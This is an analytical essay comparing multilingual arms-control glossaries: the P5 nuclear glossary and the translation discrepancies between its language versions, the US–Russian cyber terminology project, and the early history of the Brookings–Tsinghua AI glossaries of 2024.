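The five states have described China's role in different ways. The 2015 foreword says the group worked "under the leadership of" China, and the Chinese version uses 牵头 ("took the lead"). The 2022 foreword describes China as "coordinating" (协调) the joint efforts of all five, even in the years before 2015. The ministry's report also calls China the "coordinator". The other four may have become less willing to sign a text about Chinese leadership as relations worsened, but the new wording may also simply be more accurate, since the group decided by consensus.

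### The criticism

The first edition disappointed some non-nuclear-weapon states. Hoell and Persbo report complaints that the five had simply borrowed many definitions from bilateral glossaries and those of the IAEA and the nuclear test ban treaty, and that they had left out vocabulary on disarmament. One critic told them that the glossary added insult to injury, because the five were then questioning disarmament commitments they had made in 2000 and 2010.

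The complaint about borrowing is accurate but not very damaging. P5 officials replied that the five had reaffirmed earlier work by adopting existing definitions. This defence has some merit for terms from US–Russian treaties. "Self-contained dispensing mechanism", for instance, the device that aims and releases a missile's re-entry vehicles, comes from the 2010 New START treaty, to which China, France and Britain do not belong. Their acceptance of the term is a small step towards a treaty among all five, though it commits them to nothing. The defence is weaker for the IAEA's definitions, because all five were already members of the agency and used its vocabulary there.

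The five partly met the second complaint in 2022, when they added an entry on the dismantlement of nuclear warheads, the subject with which Browne had started, and gave verification its own chapter. By then seven years had passed, and most of the disappointed states had lost patience and, in 2017, negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons without the five.

A more serious objection is that the glossary stood in for disarmament. An earlier report that Hoell and Persbo quote had warned that others might see it as "lightweight, or as distraction from the task of 'real' disarmament". BASIC (2018), a London think tank that works on nuclear disarmament, calls the P5 process's focus on technical matters a sideshow and claims that most of the world sees it that way. This is a sweeping claim, and not all non-nuclear-weapon states judged the process so harshly. Officials from a group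 of 12 that includes Japan, Germany and Australia called the process an important contribution, although one of them singled out the talks on doctrine, not the glossary, as irreplaceable. An official from the more critical New Agenda Coalition, which includes Egypt and Ireland, said that the five "simply haven't done enough".

There is little evidence that the glossary stood in for disarmament in the sense that the five would otherwise have negotiated cuts. More important projects, such as the ban on producing fissile material, had stalled for other reasons. One expert who criticised the five on that subject still conceded that none of them was blocking the negotiations. The seven meetings of a few specialists did not use up diplomatic capacity needed for a disarmament treaty.

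The objection is stronger when applied to how the five states reported the glossary. They submitted both editions as an "important step" in carrying out Action 5 of the plan that all NPT parties adopted in 2010, but quoted only its call for transparency and mutual confidence. Action 5 also calls on them to reduce their stockpiles and the role of nuclear weapons in their policies, and a glossary does not directly contribute to either.

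*Nuclear Safety and P-5 Glossary* (2016), an article from Bucharest University, reaches a similar verdict on the P5 dialogue as a whole, finding that it produced no concrete steps towards disarmament and far less transparency than non-nuclear states and campaigners expected. It also reports the nuclear-weapon states' reply that more openness would endanger the protection of warheads and weaken deterrence. On this view, a glossary is close to the limit of what the five can safely publish together. Few of the disappointed states would accept that, since several nuclear powers have at times published the size of their stockpiles.

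### Did it build working contacts?

Defenders of the project argue that its value lay in the process of writing the glossary. According to the foreword to each edition, this process, rather than the finished text, was meant to increase understanding and confidence. P5 officials told Hoell and Persbo that the idea came from US–Soviet treaty negotiations, where differing interpretations of a term had caused trouble, and that writing the glossary was the "nuts and bolts" work that makes disarmament possible. One official argued that, in such a bad political climate, it was an achievement that the five states were still talking.

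The record of meetings partly supports this. In the twelve months from February 2019, the glossary group met four times, as planned. The talks on nuclear doctrine, which officials from all five states considered immensely valuable, were less regular. After a first meeting in October 2019, the five postponed the second from November to January because one state's experts were unavailable. It had not taken place by July 2020. Specialists could evidently keep meeting about definitions when a more sensitive discussion was delayed.

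But the trust that the experts had built while working on the first edition was apparently not enough to keep them meeting when relations worsened. The 2022 foreword lists no meeting of the group between the first edition and 2019, a period that includes the lapse in the formal conferences. The group resumed only after the governments had decided to revive the process. The glossary therefore looks more like a result of better relations than a cause of them, though it may have made the restart easier by providing a task that nobody objected to.

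The experts printed only what all five states accepted, which also limited what outsiders could learn from the glossary. Observers and officials from non-nuclear states said in interviews that they would understand the slow progress better if the five made clear where they disagreed. The experts could have noted disagreements over individual terms, as the American and Chinese scientists did in 2008.

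In his preface to Hoell and Persbo's study, Browne counts the common definitions among the results of the process he proposed, but he has also called the five "a cartel" and is disappointed by the lack of progress towards disarmament.

### After 2022

There is no public sign that a third phase has begun. In 2015 the five states wrote that they intended to revise and update the glossary as appropriate. In 2022 they promised only to continue discussing the topics and issues in it, which does not require another edition. They had already given priority to nuclear doctrine at the 2020 London conference, where they made talks on doctrine, but not work on the glossary, a permanent part of the process.

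Later announcements follow this pattern. The five met in Riyadh in February 2024 and in Geneva that July under Russia's chairmanship, and in Dubai in December 2024 under China's. The Chinese press release on the Dubai meeting covers nuclear doctrines and how to avoid misunderstanding them. None of the press releases in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* mentions the glossary. They are only a few sentences long, so experts may have been working on further terms without a mention, but China had good reason to announce any third phase during its year in the chair.

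Where statements for the 2026 Review Conference mention the glossary, they also treat it as finished. China's national report has one sentence on it, about the "two editions" that China helped to publish, and announces no third. Britain, which took over the chair in September 2025, reported two meetings and substantive exchanges about nuclear doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical steps to reduce that risk. The British report's passage on the P5 process, as reprinted by the James Martin Center, does not mention the glossary. Neither edition lists "strategic risk", which those exchanges covered, among its entries under "Strategic Policy".

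## The P5 entries compared in English, Chinese, French and Russian

The five states printed every entry in four languages under a single number, but neither foreword specifies which version prevails if they differ. The UN cover sheet of the P5 Working Group's 2022 submission lists English as the original language. This may refer only to the short note China submitted with the book, so it does not make the English definitions authoritative.

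Treaty drafters match terms across languages more carefully. In the US State Department's *Definitions Annex START Treaty*, the list of definitions for the 1991 US–Soviet arms reduction treaty (START I), each English term carries the number of its Russian counterpart. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two texts follow different alphabets, and every term in the annex appears in at least one other treaty document. The text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty* shows that New START put its definitions in a protocol that both parties had to carry out. A mismatch between languages could therefore have changed a party's obligations. Several mismatches may have survived in the P5 glossary because they don't affect any obligations.

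### "Reentry vehicle" and "warhead"

The 2022 edition defines a reentry vehicle as the part of a missile's front section that can survive the return through the dense atmosphere and is designed to deliver a weapon, or to test such a delivery. The warhead is the weapon itself. English, Chinese and French have separate words for the two, but the Russian text uses боеголовка (boyegolovka, "battle head") for both. Entry 1.2.4, "nuclear warhead dismantlement", appears in Russian as демонтаж ядерной боеголовки ("dismantling of a nuclear боеголовка"), and the next entry, 1.2.5, "reentry vehicle", appears as боеголовка.

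In the arms control chapter of the first edition, the P5 Working Group still used separate Russian terms for them, including боезаряд ("battle charge") for the warhead.

| Language | Reentry vehicle, 2015 | Reentry vehicle, 2022 | Warhead, 2015 | Warhead, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | reentry vehicle | reentry vehicle | warhead | warhead |
| Chinese | 再入体 ("reentry body") | 再入飞行器 ("reentry flight vehicle") | 核战斗部, with 核弹头 in brackets (both "nuclear warhead") | 核弹头 |
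| French | corps de rentrée ("reentry body") | corps de rentrée | tête ("head") or arme ("weapon") | tête nucléaire ("nuclear head") |
| Russian | боеголовка | боеголовка | боезаряд | боеголовка |

A Russian reader who applied the definition in 1.2.5 to the preceding entry would take dismantlement to mean taking apart a piece of a missile. The rest of that entry partly corrects this by requiring the separation of high explosives from nuclear material, since an empty shell contains neither. The problem remains for weapons that never had a reentry vehicle, such as air-dropped bombs. An English reader could count these as warheads, but they are not боеголовки as defined in 1.2.5.

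Negotiators have used both reentry vehicles and warheads as units for counting weapons. Under START I, in the text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights group, a new type of missile counted as carrying the most reentry vehicles its owner had put on it in a flight test. New START, which expired in February 2026, counted the warheads on deployed missiles plus one for each deployed heavy bomber, and limited the total to 1,550, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. A new type of missile tested with ten reentry vehicles but deployed with four warheads would count as ten under START I and four under New START.

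The choice matters for bombers too. In a 2018 list of Russia's nuclear forces, the Research Center for Nuclear Weapons Abolition at Nagasaki University assigned 200 weapons to Russian bombers, which counted as only about 50 under New START. Applying the treaty's rule lowers the centre's total from 1,612 to 1,462, although the number of weapons stays the same. If negotiators counted only боеголовки as entry 1.2.5 defines them, they would exclude all 200 bomber weapons, and the total would be 1,412.

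The double use of боеголовка is most likely a slip. Russians commonly use the word for warheads in general, and Russia gains nothing from confusing warheads with reentry vehicles in a non-binding text. In the 2008 US–Chinese glossary, the Chinese word 弹头 could mean either a warhead or a reentry vehicle. The P5's Chinese text avoids that ambiguity by using 再入飞行器 for reentry vehicles.

The dismantlement entry has another weakness, shared by all four languages. The US Department of Defense defines dismantlement as taking a warhead apart to eliminate it, and adds that the parts may go into another warhead or a strategic reserve. The P5 definition mentions neither the purpose nor what happens to the parts. A state that took a warhead apart for maintenance and then reassembled it could report a dismantlement under the P5 wording, but not under the American one.

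### Sixty terms and a disclaimer

The English, French (60 nouveaux termes) and Russian (60 новых терминов) forewords to the 2022 edition mention 60 new terms, while the Chinese foreword gives 60 as the total. The Chinese is right, since the book contains 60 entries: nine on arms control, four on test monitoring, seven on nuclear material, six on non-proliferation, ten on nuclear energy, ten on safety and security, twelve on verification and two in the appendix. The other three are right only if the reader understands that the book contains no other terms. At least the nine arms control entries are new, since none of them appears in the first edition's chapter on the subject.

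The forewords also describe the link to the first edition differently. In English, French and Russian, the 2022 glossary is "based on" the 2015 one, which suggests an expanded version of the old list. The Chinese foreword uses 参照 ("with reference to"), which better fits a separate list. Neither wording benefits anyone, so these differences probably come from translators' habits.

The differences between the disclaimers could matter in a negotiation. The English wording concerns what others may infer about a country's position, whereas the Chinese rules out any constraint (约束) in discussions of international agreements or other documents. If an American negotiator quoted an entry against a Chinese proposal, the Chinese negotiator could cite the Chinese disclaimer to argue that the entry must not constrain China at all.

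This release is still narrower than the French one. In French, the definitions ne sauraient engager ("cannot bind") a state or the P5, legally or politically, and this clause is not limited to discussions. A further clause protects the states' positions in negotiations.

The Chinese wording looks deliberate, or at least considered, because somebody revised the Chinese disclaimer between the 2015 and 2022 editions but left the sentence about 约束 unchanged. In the 2015 edition, an earlier sentence of the disclaimer stated that the glossary did not affect the meaning of its terms in *other* international agreements (其他国际协定), which could imply that the glossary was itself one. The 2022 edition has "any international agreement" (任何国际协定), which matches the English and removes the implication.

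### Testing "de-target"

The entry for "de-target" defines the term as not aiming missile systems at the national territory of any state in peacetime.

| Case | Result under the English definition |
|---|---|
| A missile in a silo with no target loaded | De-targeted |
| A missile aimed at open ocean | De-targeted |
| A missile aimed at a warship on the high seas | De-targeted, since the ship is outside any national territory |
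| A missile aimed at an American base in Japan | Not de-targeted, since the base is on Japanese territory |
| A missile with no target that its crew can re-aim in a minute | De-targeted |
| A bomber assigned to drop bombs on a foreign city | Outside the definition, which covers only missile systems |
| A missile aimed at a foreign city during a crisis short of war | Unclear, since the glossary does not define "peacetime" |

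The five had declared in 2000 that their nuclear weapons were not aimed at any country. The entry is broader than that declaration because "missile systems" could include conventional missiles, but narrower because it leaves out bombs and adds the conditions about peacetime and national territory. It covers missiles on submarines but does not rule out aiming missiles at fleets at sea.

The most important omission is the time needed to re-aim. The Nagasaki centre's list cites an estimate that Russia could launch about 160 ballistic missiles within 15 minutes. All of them could meet the definition while on alert if their crews waited until just before launch to load the targets. The measure would make a missile launched by accident less likely to hit a city, but it would do little to slow a deliberate attack.

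Other states could check almost none of this. A satellite can photograph a silo but cannot read the coordinates in a missile's guidance computer, and an inspector would need access to some of a nuclear state's most secret data. The verification chapter defines one possible remedy, the "information barrier", as equipment or procedures that allow a measurement without releasing secrets unrelated to its purpose. Such a barrier might confirm that no target was loaded, but it could not stop the crew from loading coordinates once the inspector had left, so the other four states would then have to rely on the government's assurances.

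The English and French headwords, "de-target" and déciblage, suggest removing an existing target, while the Chinese 不瞄准 and the Russian ненацелевание mean "not aiming". All four definitions describe the resulting state, so this difference is harmless.

A second difference matters when territory is disputed. The French definition covers the territory of any *other* country (aucun autre pays), while the English, Chinese and Russian definitions cover that of "any state", which includes a state's own territory. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so on its own view a Chinese missile aimed at Taiwan would be aimed at the territory of a state, and would not be de-targeted under the Chinese text. Under the French text, China could argue that the missile was de-targeted because Taiwan is not another country. China's diplomats are unlikely to have intended the first result, or France's the second.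 The French translator probably assumed that no state would aim missiles at its own territory.

### Four terms for inspectors

The five states did not take the definitions in the verification chapter from the IAEA, so the differences there are less likely to come from errors in existing translations.

A seal is a device that shows whether someone has opened a container. In the English entry, an effective seal has a unique identifier, so that nobody can break it and replace it with an identical one. The Chinese and Russian entries include this requirement, though in Russian the identifying mark is собственный ("its own") rather than unique. The French entry omits the requirement, which is in the last of the three English sentences. A host state could therefore argue from the French text that a plain seal without a number was enough. The omission was probably an editing mistake, since France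 has no obvious interest in weaker seals and the French entry includes the other two sentences.

A tag is an identifier attached to an item, such as a missile, so that inspectors can recognise it. The English entry covers items "accountable" under an agreement, which suggests that the parties must declare or count them. The Chinese and Russian entries cover items that an agreement limits (受……限制 and подпадающее под ограничения). If a treaty capped deployed missiles but only required the parties to declare stored ones, inspectors could expect tags on the stored missiles under the English definition, but the host could object under the Chinese or Russian one. The French entry says "as defined by" an agreement (tel que défini par), which could support either side. Because the Chinese and Russian entries share the narrower reading, it may reflect a common understanding of "accountable" rather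 than two separate mistakes.

"Perimeter-portal continuous monitoring" means watching the fence and gates of a site, such as a missile factory, around the clock. The English definition covers monitoring by staff with equipment or, potentially, by remote equipment alone, and then adds access at any time to the entire perimeter and all exits. The Chinese version puts the access clause directly after the mention of staff and mentions unmanned equipment only after a semicolon. An English reader would expect the right of access to apply to both kinds of monitoring, while a Chinese reader could limit it to monitoring with staff. If a remote camera failed, the Chinese host would have grounds to refuse to let a foreign technician walk the fence.

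The Chinese order favours the host, which may be deliberate, since China has been wary of disclosing sensitive information about its nuclear forces. But Chinese grammar makes it awkward to keep so many conditions in the English order, so a translator may have rearranged the sentence only to make it readable. The text alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The most clearly deliberate difference concerns the word "arrangement". Several entries refer to both an international "agreement" and an international "arrangement". English-speaking diplomats often use the first word for binding texts and the second for non-binding ones. The Chinese and Russian versions translate "arrangement" literally (安排 and договоренность) and don't explain it. The French adds juridiquement non contraignant ("legally non-binding") in five of the twelve entries, those on authenticating equipment, certifying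 equipment, monitoring, on-site inspection and tags. A translator is unlikely to have added the same phrase five times by accident. The French entry for "verification measure" lacks the phrase, although the English has the same pair of words, so the French drafters probably forgot it there.

### Slips and choices

A difference that recurs is probably deliberate, but most differences occur only once. For those, it helps to ask whether the version that differs from the others makes sense in its own language and whether anyone could benefit from it.

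The French entry for "nuclear weapon" in the 2015 edition wrongly describes the reaction as contrôlée ("controlled"), which is true of the reaction in a power station but not in a bomb. The English, Chinese and Russian versions have no such word. There is a stray hyphen and full stop just before contrôlée, so an editor probably failed to delete part of an earlier draft.

The definition of "safeguards conclusions" comes from the IAEA's 2001 glossary and contains errors in Chinese and Russian. In the English, inspectors may conclude that nuclear material stayed in peaceful use or was "otherwise adequately accounted for". The Chinese has 否则应另有充分的说明 ("otherwise there should be a separate, adequate explanation"), which turns part of the inspectors' finding into a demand. In one conclusion, the Russian refers to the присутствие ("presence") of undeclared production, where the English has "absence".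 The Russian uses the correct word, отсутствие, a few lines later, so a careful reader would soon notice the mistake.

The French heading for "nuclear stockpile stewardship", the work of keeping warheads reliable without test explosions, uses the English name and calls it a programme américain, although the definition below applies to any country. The translator added the word "American", probably because France has its own name for similar work.

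"Nuclear declaratory policy" is harder to classify. The English entry defines it as policy related to nuclear forces that a state announces in public, while the Russian entry refers to policy related to the *use* (использованием) of nuclear forces. A public statement about the size of a stockpile clearly falls under the English definition, but a Russian official could exclude it as a statement about numbers. The Russian drafters may have wanted to keep figures out of the definition. However, использование is a broad word that could cover basing and alert levels as well as firing, whereas the next entry uses применение for the use of nuclear weapons in an attack. Perhaps the translator added использование only because the sentence sounded incomplete without it. Ruling out either explanation would require the drafts or an account from one of the negotiators.

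## The US–Russian glossary of cyber terms, 2011 and 2014

*Critical Terminology Foundations* gives agreed definitions of cyber terms in English and Russian. The EastWest Institute and the Information Security Institute of Moscow State University ran the project as Track II talks between Russian and American experts, and published editions in 2011 and 2014. The experts had no cyber treaty between their countries to copy from, whereas the P5 experts could copy many of their nuclear definitions from treaties and the IAEA.

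### How the teams reached agreement

Before the first edition, diplomats had failed to reach a common understanding on most aspects of cybersecurity, as Gady and Austin found in *Russia, The United States, And Cyber Diplomacy*, an EastWest Institute paper. The institute's *Russia-U.S. Bilateral on Cybersecurity* (2011) reports that several bodies had sponsored unofficial attempts at a joint cyber glossary for over a decade, but the drafters got stuck on the word "cybersecurity".

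Karl Rauscher of the EastWest Institute and Valery Yaschenko of the Moscow institute led the new attempt. Their teams studied how people used the terms and which ones were needed, consulted existing lexicons, argued over each definition and then wrote it out in English and Russian. They released the first edition on 27 April 2011. A message on a mailing list of OASIS, an organisation that develops computing standards, reproduces its terms:

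| Heading | Number | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| The Theatre | 6 | cyberspace, cyber infrastructure and cyber services, each with a second entry for its "critical" form |
| The Modes of Aggravation | 5 | cyber conflict, cyber war, cyber crime, cyber terrorism, cyber security |
| The Art | 9 | cyber attack, cyber counter-attack, cyber warfare, cyber exploitation, cyber deterrent, cyber defense, cyber defensive countermeasure, and cyber capabilities of two kinds, offensive and defensive |

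These add up to 20, although "cyber security" fits oddly with crime and war. The second edition, *Critical Terminology Foundations (updated version)* by Godwin, Kulpin and colleagues (2014), added another 20. The EastWest Institute's *Critical Terminology Foundations 2* (2014), which announced that edition, gives the number of terms in the first as 40. This must be a mistake for the combined total, since Yaschenko had named 40 as the target for the whole glossary at a Brussels meeting held between the two editions.

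Yaschenko said the aim was to avoid technical and scientific arguments and offer "clear and useful 'political' definitions". The entries are therefore short, often a single sentence. Their brevity made agreement easier, but in many cases readers must decide for themselves whether a term applies.

The American contributors came from Northrop Grumman, Microsoft and George Washington University, according to Threatpost's *U.S., Russian Officials Work to Define Cybersecurity Terms*. The Moscow institute was probably closer to its government, since its director, Vladislav Sherstyuk, was a general. Concordiam's *Russia has been at the vanguard of militarizing cyberspace* also describes him as a former deputy secretary. But neither government signed anything, so Threatpost was wrong to report that "the two countries" had agreed to rules for cyber warfare.

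### "Information security" and "cybersecurity"

Earlier drafters had been unable to define "cybersecurity" because the Russians considered it inseparable from the larger subject of information security. Russian officials had given the UN General Assembly their definitions on that subject in 1999 and 2000. *Compilation of Existing Cybersecurity and Information Security Related Definitions* (Maurer and Morgus, 2014) reprints them beside American ones. The Russian "information area" includes networks and the information in them, but also "individual and social consciousness". An "information weapon" can be a means of manipulating a population to destabilise the state, so a foreign broadcast could be a weapon even if it damaged no computer.

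American officials used a narrower definition. A 2010 US government glossary defines cybersecurity as the ability to protect or defend the use of cyberspace from cyber attacks. The 2009 Cyberspace Policy Review explicitly excludes information policy unrelated to national security or to securing the infrastructure.

Under the Russian definitions, a foreign government that publishes false stories about a neighbour's election online could be attacking the neighbour's information security. An American engineer would find no cybersecurity problem, because the servers are working as their owner intended. Each side had a reason to insist on its own term. An agreement on "information security" could give a government grounds to treat unwelcome journalism as aggression, but one limited to "cybersecurity" would not cover what Moscow feared. GeoHistory's *US-Russia Cybersecurity Cooperation* describes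 that fear as concern about foreign influence on the Russian population and its leaders, and adds that Americans rarely understand it.

The teams solved the problem by treating "cyber" as a subset of "information". They began with words that contained "cyber" and postponed "information security" to the second edition. The entries fit together as follows:

| Term | Agreed definition, in substance |
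|---|---|
| Cyberspace | An *electronic* medium through which people create, transmit, receive, store, process and delete information |
| Information space | *Any* medium through which people do these things |
| Cybersecurity | A property of cyberspace: the ability to resist intentional and unintentional threats |
| Information security | A property of information space: the ability to resist threats, respond and recover |

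A printed leaflet is therefore only in information space, while an e-mail is also in cyberspace. *US-Russian dictionary defines cyber war, other concepts* (Jackson, 2011) quotes the first edition's entry for cybersecurity, which includes unintentional threats. This suits the Russian безопасность, which covers safety as well as security, better than it suits the English word.

The arrangement sorts information by medium, but the dispute was about content. The false election stories are on a website, so they are in both cyberspace and information space. Neither security entry specifies whether a false story is a threat, so a Russian reader could count it as one under both terms and an American reader under neither, and both could cite the agreed text.

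The Russian team made a concession by accepting a definition of "information space" that does not mention consciousness. The concession may have seemed small, since "threats" is broad enough to cover the subject. The entry for "information war" is similarly broad. A 2011 paper by Russia's armed forces lists mass psychological manipulation among the aims of such a war, along with forcing a state to take decisions that favour its opponent. The agreed entry mentions only information operations for "politico-military purposes", a phrase that could cover psychological manipulation but doesn't commit Americans to saying so.

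There is slight evidence that Russian officials came to use both concepts. A concept paper for a Russian cybersecurity strategy, which Maurer and Morgus also quote, has separate entries for "cybersecurity" and "information space". The idea of two nested terms may come from the joint glossary, but the definitions differ. The concept paper keeps consciousness in its definition of information space, and it defines cybersecurity as a set of conditions that protect cyberspace, whereas the joint glossary defines it as an ability to resist.

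GeoHistory is more critical, calling the project unsuccessful and arguing that the agreed definitions did not match in translation. This is plausible, because the teams wrote the two language versions after agreeing on the substance, and the P5 made similar mistakes despite far more official scrutiny. A mismatch would be a serious fault in a glossary of agreed definitions, though one or two bad translations would not spoil all 40 entries.

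### Attack, war and critical infrastructure

A "cyber attack" is the offensive use of a cyber weapon with intent to harm a designated target. A "cyber weapon" is software, firmware (the software built into a device) or hardware designed or applied to cause damage through the cyber domain. Because a tool need not be designed for damage to count, an ordinary administrator's tool becomes a weapon when an intruder uses it to wipe a disk. The definition of an attack sets no minimum level of damage and does not require the attack to succeed.

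The *Tallinn Manual* of 2013, a study of international law from NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, does set a minimum level of harm. It defines a "cyber attack" as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. The US glossary of 2010 is broader in another way, since it includes stealing controlled information. Some common cases would count as cyber attacks under some of the three texts but not others.

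| Case | EastWest–Moscow | US glossary, 2010 | *Tallinn Manual*, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware makes a power station's turbine destroy itself | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| An intruder copies secret plans and changes nothing | Probably not; "cyber espionage" has its own entry | Attack | Not an attack |
| A flood of traffic blocks a bank's website for a day | Probably an attack | Attack | Probably not an attack |
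| A worm spreads at random and disables equipment that keeps patients alive | Doubtful, since nobody designated a target | Doubtful, for the same reason | Attack, if its makers could expect deaths |

"Cyber war" is an escalated cyber conflict between states, in which state actors carry out cyber attacks against cyber infrastructure as part of a military campaign. The war is "declared" if an authority of one party formally declares it, and "de facto" otherwise.

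The military campaign condition would work best as a threshold. Under the definition, a state that blacked out its neighbour's cities with no military campaign under way would not be waging cyber war, however many people died, whereas a brief attack on an army's telephone network during an invasion could count as cyber war. This test is useful because outsiders can usually see an invasion, but may argue for months about the damage from a piece of malware. However, an attacker can stay below the threshold by not sending troops. It is also unclear whether a series of cyber attacks by a military unit could itself be a campaign.

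The condition about state actors is harder to check. Georgia's National Security Concept of 2011 accuses Russia of large-scale cyber attacks alongside its ground, air and naval attacks in 2008. The condition is met if Russian soldiers or intelligence officers carried out the cyber attacks, but not if patriotic volunteers did. The entry for "cyber warfare" is broader, because state actors need only authorise the attacks, which may accompany any "government campaign". A state that hired criminals to carry out the attacks could therefore engage in cyber warfare without being in a cyber war.

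The glossary also makes retaliation a condition of cyber war. It defines "cyber conflict" as a tense situation in which unwelcome cyber attacks result in retaliation, and cyber war as an escalated form of cyber conflict, so a country too weak to retaliate could never be in a cyber war. The drafters can hardly have intended this, and a lawyer would have to remove the condition before anyone used the entry in an agreement.

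The glossary defines "critical cyber infrastructure" but not "critical infrastructure". It defines cyber infrastructure as the people, processes and systems that make up cyberspace. This definition would cover the computers that control a dam more easily than the dam itself.

The official terms are broader, and they differ in what makes something critical. A 2013 American executive order defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating" effect on security, the economy or public health or safety. This could serve as a threshold, although somebody would have to decide what is debilitating. Russia's UN submissions refer to "vital structures", such as transport, banks and state administration, and the test is whether deliberate influence on their information resources could directly affect national security.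 Quiet changes to a ministry's records might meet the Russian test well before they did enough damage to meet the American one.

### What became of the terms

Rauscher called agreed terms "the prerequisite for rules of the road for cyber conflict", and his institute planned to take them to a multilateral group in London in June 2011. By 2014 there were plans for versions in Chinese, French, Hebrew and other languages. To fulfil the authors' hopes, a government would have had to use the definitions.

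In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed to set up an official working group, which held its first meeting in Washington that November. The White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission* describes the group's subject as threats "to and in the Use of" information and communication technologies (ICTs). The governments thus avoided naming the group after either "cybersecurity" or "information security". The phrase conveniently covers what Americans mean by cybersecurity, which is threats *to* ICTs, and could also cover hostile content, as a threat *in the use of* ICTs.

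The two governments also agreed on confidence-building measures, meant to keep a misunderstood cyber incident from causing a crisis. Under one measure, their computer emergency teams would exchange technical signs of an attack, according to the official text reposted by MilitarySpot. A team can share the internet address of an attacking machine without agreeing on a definition of cyber war. The measures have a similar aim to the glossary, and people who had worked on the glossary may have influenced the talks, but the wording of the text is not evidence of this. It uses "cyber incident" and "ICT security incidents", neither of which is among the 20 terms in the 2011 glossary.

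Stronger evidence against adoption comes from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which both countries belong. In December 2013 its members adopted a set of confidence-building measures, the ninth of which refers to "the absence of agreed terminology". Under that measure, members would volunteer lists of their national terms and, in the longer run, try to produce a consensus glossary. The United States and Russia accepted this measure two and a half years after the first edition of their glossary, so they evidently did not regard its 20 terms as settled.

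American agencies also kept their own vocabulary. A 2013 glossary from NIST, the US standards institute, repeats the American definition of "cyber attack" from 2010. Maurer and Morgus list the joint glossary under "Other Source", with the Oxford dictionaries and technical standards, rather than with the texts of states and intergovernmental organisations.

Both governments took part in the UN expert group on state behaviour online, which was titled "Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications in the Context of International Security". In November 2021 they submitted a joint draft resolution on cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber detente and the Biden-Putin Summit* (2021). They wrote it without first adopting the glossary, which counts against Rauscher's claim that agreed terms had to come first. But a resolution is much less than rules for cyber conflict,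 and in June 2021 the Belfer Center's *US-Russian Contention in Cyberspace* still treated it as an open question whether such rules were necessary or even possible.

The glossary would have been of little help in negotiating the UN convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. It defines "cyber crime" as the use of cyberspace for purposes that national or international law treats as criminal, but the negotiators had to decide which acts the law should treat as criminal. The convention's long title refers to crimes committed by means of "information and communications technology systems", which is close to the neutral wording of 2013.

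The agreed definition of "cyber war" did not become standard among specialists either. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, traces most definitions of cyberwar to the *Tallinn Manual*. *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (2026), a paper on the website of Thailand's foreign ministry, finds that no definition is universally accepted yet.

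## The Brookings–Tsinghua AI glossaries of 2024

On 30 August 2024, American and Chinese experts on AI and national security published two glossaries, one from each team, with the same 26 headings in the same order. The definitions under most headings differ, and under a few the teams describe different things. The P5 glossary and the US–Russian cyber glossary were each intended as a single shared text. The AI experts also planned one at first, but decided to leave the differences visible.

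### From a joint glossary to two texts

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS began their dialogue in October 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped start it at Brookings, explained why in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a panel discussion among participants. A computer program had recently beaten the best human players of the board game Go, and people in Washington and Beijing were talking about an AI arms race, but the two countries communicated very little on the subject.

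The teams met in neutral countries, or by video during the pandemic, and published nothing for the first few years. They exchanged memos before the early rounds, and Meserole thought the most useful ones covered how AI systems fail. If each side believes the other is unaware of these failures, both have a reason to cut corners on safety. From the memos, each team learned that the other understood the problem. As in the later glossaries, each team wrote down its own view and did not have to sign the other's.

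Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence who led the American delegation, said the lack of shared definitions soon limited how precisely the teams could understand each other. At the seventh round, the teams set up a terminology working group, which first met by video on 10 August 2023 (CISS, 2023). At its second meeting, on 19 September, the experts discussed 25 entries that appeared on both teams' lists and agreed to settle the principles of a "joint glossary" and then publish it (CISS, 2023).

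Their next progress report was more ambiguous. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) describes a single manual that would foster common understanding "while acknowledging differences". The Chinese team had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, "with 25 terms achieving joint interpretation". The claim of joint interpretation is probably overstated, because the same number of terms had only overlapped in September, and the teams did not discuss their first six terms until they met in Munich in February 2024. CISS also dates the count to February 2023, but it must mean 2024, because the working group did not exist in February 2023.

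The American account of the Munich meeting is clearer about the method. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), the teams compared the definitions already published by their governments' agencies and did not seek "the lowest common denominator of a shared definition".

Neither account explains why the joint text was dropped. One possible reason is that readers would have learned little from a compromise definition about what either government meant. The Pentagon had defined autonomous weapons in a directive, and China had set out its position in a UN working paper. Time may have mattered too. Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, said the P5 glossary had encouraged her team, but noted that the five states had needed ten years of difficult discussions. The AI group published about a year after its first meeting.

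Some people described the result without keeping the distinction. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, called it a "common glossary", and Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, called it a "shared glossary". A reader of either would expect agreed definitions.

### Authors, sources and disclaimers

CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) names all 14 members of the Chinese working group. Most worked at Tsinghua or other civilian universities. Two were professors at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces, and two were retired senior colonels who had taught or done research at the National Defense University. The Chinese edition lists the two colonels without their ranks.

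The American text credits only the Brookings staff who coordinated and edited it and "the U.S. experts involved" in the dialogue. Kahl's role is public, and Meserole and Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, have spoken about the talks. But a reader cannot tell which Americans chose a given definition, or whether any of them had worked with the weapons in question.

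Both teams relied heavily on existing sources. The American team took most of its military definitions from the Defense Department's dictionary, directives and joint doctrine. For robots and unmanned systems it used NIST publications, and for some terms the department does not define it used think tanks. The Chinese team used military encyclopaedias and dictionaries, national technical standards, white papers on AI standardisation and the 2022 UN working paper. It cited the People's Liberation Army's book of military terms only once, for "weapons and equipment".

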